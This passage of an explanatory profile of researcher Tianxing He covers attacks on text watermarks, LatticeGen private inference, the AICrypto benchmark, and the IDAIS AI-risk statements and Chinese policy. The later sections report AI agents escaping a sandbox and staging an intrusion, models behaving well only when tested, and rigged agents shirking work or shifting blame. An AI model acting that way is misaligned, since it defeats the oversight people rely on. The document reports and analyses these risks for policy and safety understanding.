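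Another token-level scheme, Unigram-Watermark, uses the same green list for every token. It resisted Parrot slightly better than k-SemStamp, detecting 82.7% of the news texts. However, an attacker with access to the detector can learn the whole list by submitting each word of the vocabulary, repeated many times. This attack fails against SemStamp because its allowed regions change from sentence to sentence and its encoder and hyperplanes are secret.

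Neither sentence-level watermark reduced text quality much on automatic metrics. In the first paper, perplexity was 10.02 without a watermark, 10.20 with SemStamp and 12.17 with KGW. In the second, it was 11.89 without a watermark and 11.82 with k-SemStamp. Repetitive text can also score well on perplexity, but a measure of variety barely changed either. The generator was OPT-1.3B, a small model whose prose was weak even without a watermark. One k-SemStamp sample that the paper presents as coherent includes "Adam is living with Dinah and is still angry with Adam".

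The clusters also make k-SemStamp specific to one kind of text. When the researchers used an encoder trained on news to watermark book summaries, detection after Parrot paraphrasing fell from 86.3% to 65.5%. They call this drop minor, but it puts k-SemStamp below the 72.9% scored by SIR, a token-level watermark that accounts for meaning.

### Stronger rewriting and later watermarks

In both papers, the paraphraser received one sentence at a time, so the sentences stayed in order. According to the first paper, SemStamp does not withstand attacks that reorder sentences, and it works less well when machine text sits inside a larger human text.

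Even ordinary paraphrasing can disrupt the sequence. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 reword 500 texts, and most of the results had a different number of sentences. If a paraphraser splits the fourth sentence in two, the fifth follows a different sentence, which may allow different regions. The fifth sentence can then stop counting as evidence even if it is unchanged. In their test, the share of SemStamp texts detected at a 5% false positive rate fell from 91% to 22%. Deleting a fifth of the sentences at random reduced it to about 50%.

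AliMark avoids this chain of dependence by assigning each sentence the next block of a single secret bit sequence. The detector looks for the best alignment between the text and the sequence. It also tries merging each pair of neighbouring sentences and splitting each sentence, in case the paraphraser had split or merged the originals.

SimMark (Dabiriaghdam and Wang, 2025) accepts a sentence if its similarity to the previous one falls within a fixed interval, such as a cosine between 0.68 and 0.76. It uses an off-the-shelf encoder and needed 7.1 candidates per sentence on book summaries. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 59.7% of watermarked news texts reworded by GPT-3.5, a little above k-SemStamp's published 55.5%. Dabiriaghdam and Wang took the SemStamp and k-SemStamp detection figures from the earlier papers because they could not fully reproduce them, and their own k-SemStamp results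 on book summaries differed substantially from the published ones.

*PMark* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a different ranking when it tested all three methods on web text from OPT-1.3B. After GPT-3.5 paraphrasing, SemStamp detected 73.5% of watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate, k-SemStamp 62.9% and SimMark 16.0%. On book summaries, SemStamp detected 79.6%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Both SemStamp figures are far above AliMark's 22%, even though AliMark allowed a higher false positive rate. The most likely reason is that the paraphrases differed in how much they disturbed sentence boundaries. A robustness figure for SemStamp is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the attack.

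PMark detected 97.8% of the web texts. It draws 64 candidates for each sentence, ranks them by their similarity to a secret direction in the embedding space, and keeps the upper or lower half, depending on a secret bit. It does this four times, each time with a new direction, so each sentence carries four pieces of evidence instead of one. It then picks one of the four remaining candidates at random.

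PMark's secret bits still depend on a sentence's position, so reordering the sentences weakens the watermark. *SAMark* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same allowed region for every sentence in a response, so sentence order does not matter, and changes the region between responses. It caught up to 90.2% of texts at a 1% false positive rate after whole paragraphs were paraphrased. Tests of these newer methods can still be narrow. For example, *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026), which marks units smaller than a sentence, was tested only on English news of up to 256 tokens from one model.

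### Short texts, cost and the provider's cooperation

A watermark that gives one piece of evidence per sentence needs a fair number of sentences. If a text has only three sentences that the detector can score, all three will land in allowed regions by chance one time in 64, so no threshold can catch the text while keeping false positives below 1%. SemStamp had a higher AUC than KGW for texts of 100 to 400 tokens, but the paper reports no results for shorter texts. Huo and colleagues found that deleting words and substituting synonyms damaged the earlier sentence-level watermarks, because losing even one sentence changes the score a lot.

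Text whose meaning is largely fixed is hard to watermark this way at any length. Correct translations of a sentence, for example, all mean roughly the same thing, so the candidates tend to fall in the same few regions however many the model generates. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) found that SemStamp performed weakly on such tasks even without a paraphrase attack.

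Restricting the meaning can also distort what the model writes. Suppose 90% of the natural next sentences lie in one region and 10% in another, and the watermark allows one of the two regions at random. Sentences from the rarer region then appear half the time. PMark's analysis proves that SemStamp avoids this distortion, averaged over keys, only if every region is equally probable, which random hyperplanes cannot guarantee. *Beyond Semantic Narrowing* (2026) measures the share of natural sentences that a watermark excludes, but notes that this share does not measure lost diversity or quality. SemStamp needs 20.9 candidates per accepted sentence, so it excludes roughly 95% of natural sentences.

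The SemStamp researchers respond to concerns about computation by saying that a server can generate many candidates at once, since they all continue the same text. That saves time but not computation. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) calls this parallel sampling "highly wasteful", while token-level watermarks add almost no computation. In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026), k-SemStamp took about 12 times as long as a token-level method. Newer designs still sample many tokens for each one they output. Huo and colleagues put the number at 64 for SemStamp, 100 for PMark and 47 for SAMark.

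A more basic objection is that watermarks mark only the text of people who choose to use them. A provider has to pay for the extra sampling, and a user can avoid the watermark by switching to another model. SimMark partly addresses this because a company can apply it to someone else's model without access to the token probabilities. *OpenStamp* (2026) describes a watermark for open-source models and reports better detection after paraphrasing than SIR, which caught about 75% at a 1% false positive rate. Neither method can mark text that a person generates at home with an unwatermarked model.

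Outsiders may also struggle to check whether a provider uses a token-level watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), which audited a production model, reports that a model's own preference for certain words can look the same as a watermark. Its test can also miss a real watermark that is inactive at the position examined.

### Hiding the text from the server

Someone who asks a cloud service for a story, a restaurant recommendation or a business plan reveals both the request and the answer to the provider. *LatticeGen* (Zhang, Tianxing He and colleagues, 2023; published in the Findings of NAACL 2024) proposed a way to hide both. The server still does most of the computation, but a client program on the user's side chooses the tokens.

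At each step, the client sends the server several tokens in shuffled order, one from the real text and the rest noise. For each token, the server computes the probabilities of possible next tokens and returns them. The client samples the next real token using the probabilities for the current real one, generates new noise tokens, and sends them all back in shuffled order. The client processes the prompt the same way, except that the real tokens are already fixed.

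The growing record of options is called a lattice. With two tokens at each of ten steps, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths through it, and only the client knows which one is real. But most of these paths are nonsense, so a malicious provider can look for one that reads like natural text by using beam search, which builds paths token by token and keeps only the most probable ones.

The researchers' first noise scheme used words similar to the real ones. It failed almost completely because the noise words did not follow on from each other, so the real text was by far the most probable path. In the second scheme, the client generated the noise as an independent text and made it more predictable than the real one. A beam search then found the noise and recovered only 16.8% of the real tokens. But the provider can delete the path it finds and look at the remaining tokens, which are mostly the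 real text when there are two tokens per step.

In the final scheme, most noise tokens continue the noise text, but at a random 5% or 10% of generation steps, the client draws the noise token from the probabilities that follow the real text. The noise then branches off from the real story, and the most probable path tends to jump between the real text and the noise. The table shows how much of the text the repeated search recovered, where a BERTScore of 1 would mean all of it.

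| Model and noise | Tokens recovered, two per step | Tokens recovered, three per step | BERTScore, two per step | BERTScore, three per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, similar words | 99.3% | 98.5% | 0.894 | 0.882 |
| OPT-1.3B, independent text | 84.4% | 74.9% | 0.784 | 0.676 |
| OPT-1.3B, mixed | 65.1% | 51.1% | 0.531 | 0.393 |
| Llama 2 7B, mixed | 71.3% | 56.5% | 0.618 | 0.410 |

These figures describe the best of the paths the search produces, and the provider would not know which path is best. Since every real token ends up in one of the paths, the best path contains at least 50% of the real tokens with two tokens per step and at least 33% with three.

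According to the paper's abstract, more than half of the meaning stays hidden. If BERTScore is read loosely as the share of meaning revealed, this is true with three tokens per step but not with two. An average can also conceal serious leaks. In one of the paper's samples, a single recovered path contains a sentence from the real story word for word, "Humanity has been here since the beginning". A person reading the lattice might recover more than a beam search does, which the researchers acknowledge they did not test.

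The protection reduces quality because the model works from a history full of noise. On short stories of up to 60 tokens, the perplexity of OPT-1.3B rose from 21.3 to 34.1 with two tokens per step and to 35.9 with three. The stories also matched their prompts less well. Sending back only a similar word in place of each real token raised perplexity to 230. The researchers advise against using LatticeGen where facts or consistency matter.

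To limit the damage, the server considers every combination of the last four tokens. That makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations with two tokens per step and 3⁴ = 81 with three. On one graphics processor, generation became 4.8 times slower with two and 25.5 times slower with three. With three, the setting that hides more than half of the meaning, a 60-token passage would take about 20 seconds instead of less than one, not counting network delays.

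LatticeGen also needs a provider willing to fine-tune a model to read lattices and to share its token probabilities. Dabiriaghdam and Wang point out that providers often withhold these probabilities because competitors could use them to copy the model. The LatticeGen researchers note that letting users control sampling could make it easier to extract harmful text. The provider also couldn't apply SemStamp, because it can't check which region a sentence falls in without knowing which tokens are real.

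*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) lists LatticeGen among the tools that obscure a model's output, while many other tools protect only the prompt. Newer proposals try to avoid LatticeGen's loss of quality. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) proposes running the steps that involve the user's data on a protected virtual machine the user controls, and leaving the heavy computation to the cloud, to try to keep the output unchanged. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) proposes disguising the data and transforming the model's components to match, so that providers can keep their existing equipment and software.

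## Work at Tsinghua and the IDAIS statements on AI risk

In April 2024, a few months before moving from Seattle to Beijing, Tianxing He gave a talk at Tsinghua on the risks of deploying language models. The abstract is probably Tianxing He's fullest explanation of the research's purpose. In it, Tianxing He wrote that language models bring "substantial AI safety concerns" along with their benefits.

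The talk covered the stress tests of metrics under "red teaming", and SemStamp and LatticeGen under "blue teaming". The abstract describes SemStamp as resilient to paraphrasing, which overstates the results against GPT-3.5. All this work addresses everyday risks, such as machine text that nobody recognises as such or private writing that a provider can read. The abstract does not mention AI systems escaping human control, a central concern of the two IDAIS statements that Tianxing He signed over the next 15 months.

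At Tsinghua, Tianxing He leads a group the university lists as the Free-Spirited Research Group. It studies what harm AI could do to society and how to prevent it, and whether AI can simulate, to some extent, how human societies change. The university calls the first topic "AI security", while Tianxing He's homepage calls it "AI safety". The Chinese word 安全 covers both security (protecting a system from attackers) and safety (protecting people from the system). The homepage also mentions part-time work at the Xiongan AI Institute near Beijing and has advertised jobs for video game developers.

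Tianxing He also organises a monthly lunch on AI safety in Tsinghua's FIT Building, with two student presentations each time. Anyone in Beijing who works on the subject can apply by email with a short introduction and a CV in Chinese.

### AICrypto and other recent work

*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models understand cryptography and whether they can break weak examples of it. Tianxing He is the last author. The first version of the benchmark had 135 multiple-choice questions, 150 capture-the-flag challenges and 18 proof problems. The version published in 2026 has 30 proof problems.

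In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver must exploit a weakness in a system to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. The weakness is often a careless use of a sound method. For example, RSA can encrypt a message m, written as a number, by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by a public number n. Suppose n is 3,337, far smaller than in real use. If m is 12, its cube is 1,728, which is smaller than n, so the remainder is also 1,728 and anyone can recover m by taking the cube root. If m is 20, its cube is 8,000 and the remainder is 1,326, so taking the cube root of the remainder doesn't recover m. Real systems prevent the first case by padding short messages.

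Cryptography experts wrote reference solutions and detailed scoring rubrics so that a program could mark the proofs. Its marks correlated highly with those of human experts. This is reassuring, although Tianxing He's earlier work showed that a metric can correlate well with human judgments overall and still miss particular errors.

The researchers tested 17 models. The best ones matched or surpassed human experts at recalling concepts, exploiting common vulnerabilities and writing routine proofs. On his homepage, Tianxing He sums up the first version by calling language models "pretty good at undergraduate-level crypto".

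A capture-the-flag challenge has a weakness that its setter already knows about, so solving one does not show that a model can discover new weaknesses in the cryptography that real systems use.

Another recent paper, *Demonstrations of Integrity Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems*, shows how someone can rig one agent in a team of AI agents to shift blame, boast, favour itself or avoid work while the team keeps functioning. *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage*, the source of the 2025 result on GPT-4o, describes an attack on models that read both images and text. VacSim tests vaccine policies on a simulated population of 100 AI agents, and SimCity simulates the economy of a growing city.

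### Who signed the IDAIS statements

The first IDAIS meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Its conveners were the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the dialogues, takes no money from corporate AI labs. Yao is dean of both IIIS and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Tianxing He works.

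A copy of the IDAIS website lists Tianxing He as a signatory at Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025, but not at Oxford in 2023 or Beijing in March 2024. The IDAIS page of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, lists Tianxing He only for Venice, but its Shanghai list is incomplete, since it also omits Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who both signed there.

It is not confirmed whether Tianxing He signed the statement from the fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) and *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) name only the four original conveners in their text, though the second prints the whole statement. The London statement warns that people with minimal resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. It recommends, among other things, that leading AI countries learn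 to evaluate such capabilities themselves.

### The Venice statement

The Venice meeting ran from 5 to 8 September 2024, the month Tianxing He joined Tsinghua. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) predicts that AI will surpass human intelligence within decades and notes that many experts think this is imminent. It warns that losing control of such systems, or using them maliciously, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the science needed to control them does not yet exist.

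A public good benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it, so each country is tempted to leave AI safety work to others. The signatories ask states to cooperate on safety even while competing to build more capable AI.

They want each state to set up an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents, and they want an international body to bring these authorities together. States would register models, report incidents, and agree on tripwires and contingency plans. The body could later help enforce common standards, for instance by making market access conditional on compliance.

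Under the Venice proposal, developers would have to show that their systems will not cross red lines such as those agreed at the Beijing meeting. The Beijing statement called for a ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. A model below certain early-warning capability thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would need a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe, and independent auditors would check it.

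The signatories ask for more than testing because tests give only a coarse picture of a model. For example, if a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures. The statement also proposes monitoring after release and automatic checks that shut a model down if someone runs it outside the conditions it was designed for.

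The last request is for independent research, with funding that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. Part of the money would pay for methods to check a developer's safety claims without exposing confidential information. States might eventually use similar methods to check each other, including mechanisms built into AI chips.

The statement sets no figure for any threshold and acknowledges that scientists still need to agree on the red lines. Keeping safety separate from geopolitical competition has proved difficult. The founding chairman and the director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence both signed at Venice. Six months later, the US put the academy on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the listing doesn't forbid non-commercial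 contact but will probably discourage exchanges anyway.

### The Shanghai statement

The Safe AI Forum hosted the Shanghai meeting on 22–25 July 2025 with the Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The resulting statement, also known as the "Shanghai Consensus", focuses on deception by AI systems. *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, whose chief executive also signed the statement, notes that earlier IDAIS statements had placed the risks largely in the future. The Shanghai statement says that some existing systems show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". It supports this claim with several examples and case studies, and warns of growing evidence that more advanced systems may deceive people and escape control.

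Capability and propensity need different evidence. A model that breaks out of a test environment because a tester told it to has shown only that it can. Propensity means doing such things without being asked, which is harder to establish because the wording of a test can prompt the behaviour. Incidents since the meeting have made the concern about control more concrete. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes an intrusion in July 2026 by OpenAI agents that had escaped. The next month, the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. These cases support the warning about control more directly than the one about deception, since software can get past a barrier without misleading anyone.

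Deception would also undermine the kind of assurance proposed at Venice. A model that recognised tests and behaved well only during them could pass all 10,000, and the calculation above could not then be used to predict its behaviour in ordinary use.

The Shanghai signatories make three requests:

1. Developers of advanced AI should have to provide safety assurance, through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring before and after release.
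2. The international community should set verifiable red lines for what AI systems must never do, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.
3. Governments and others should invest in research on systems that are safe by design, instead of adding safeguards later.

The word "verifiable" makes the second request demanding. Inspectors could, for example, look for evidence that a model had copied itself to an outside server without permission, but a rule against "seeking power" would first need a test that countries accept, and a deceptive model might pass that test. The third request is a research goal, since nobody at Venice claimed to know how to make such systems safe.

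### Tianxing He's own views on extreme risk

Tianxing He does not appear to have published an interview, essay or post in Chinese or English that gives a personal view of catastrophic AI risk. The signatures are therefore the main public evidence, and they show agreement with a shared text. The Venice statement's wording about timing is broad enough that someone who expects superhuman AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2050 could both sign it, and the statement gives no probability of catastrophe. The signatures also do not show which proposals Tianxing He considers most important, or whether Tianxing He helped to draft them.

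Tianxing He is not among the initial individual signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, although others who signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, such as Adam Gleave and Brian Tse, are. We can infer little from this, because people leave their names off open letters for many reasons.

### Influence on policy

After the Shanghai meeting, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. The signatories include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council. Another signatory, Wei Kai, directs the AI institute at CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank that promotes voluntary safety commitments among Chinese AI companies.

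Chinese policy has moved in the direction these statements recommend. The Straits Times traces the change to September 2024, when a government safety framework first described a future loss of control in which AI copies itself, obtains outside resources and competes with humans for power. An expanded version in September 2025 added the principle of "preventing loss of control". In May 2026, regulators issued guidelines requiring developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents. In July, President Xi Jinping said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

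It is hard to credit the statements Tianxing He signed with much of this. The 2024 framework came out in the same month as the Venice statement, so officials had presumably drafted most of it earlier. The Beijing red lines are a more plausible influence because they also covered self-copying and power-seeking, and scientists had presented them to senior officials that March. But these ideas were already common in writing on AI risk. The 2025 framework came out two months after the Shanghai meeting, so the meeting may have had some influence, but the timing doesn't show that it did.

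Officials may also mean something different by "control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the July 2026 events, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that the term can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Although Xi's speech contained his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI, Arcesati finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders share the international safety community's worry about AI systems with the wrong goals. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group attributes the change in tone to China's improved models and its leaders' new reason to look responsible. When Chinese models lagged behind, she argues, leaders could treat the safety of the most advanced models as a distant problem.

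MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official remarks, takes a more hopeful view. It includes Premier Li Qiang's call for a global governance framework at the 2025 conference, just after the Shanghai dialogue. But Concordia AI found Li's main messages very similar to those he gave in 2024, before the Venice and Shanghai meetings, and found no clear way of implementing the conference's action plan.

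Institutions have changed more slowly than speeches. Yao, Fu Ying and Xue Lan help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. AI Frontiers reported later that year that it had no dedicated staff or budget and had taken little substantive action on global risks. That assessment predates the 2026 guidelines, but in DigiChina's collection Lu still describes China's requirements for the underlying models as modest. Xi also reaffirmed support for open-source AI. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or reliably monitor its use, which makes the monitoring requested in both statements much harder.

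Lu said a US-China dialogue on AI was still taking shape after Xi's July speech, and thought safety might be one of the few areas where the two countries' interests begin to overlap. In September, The Straits Times reported that their disputes over AI policy and industry practices would feature prominently in bilateral talks later that month. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* looks at that summer's wider international meetings. The US took part in one of them only at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth. In the consultations before that meeting, most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked capacity-building first.
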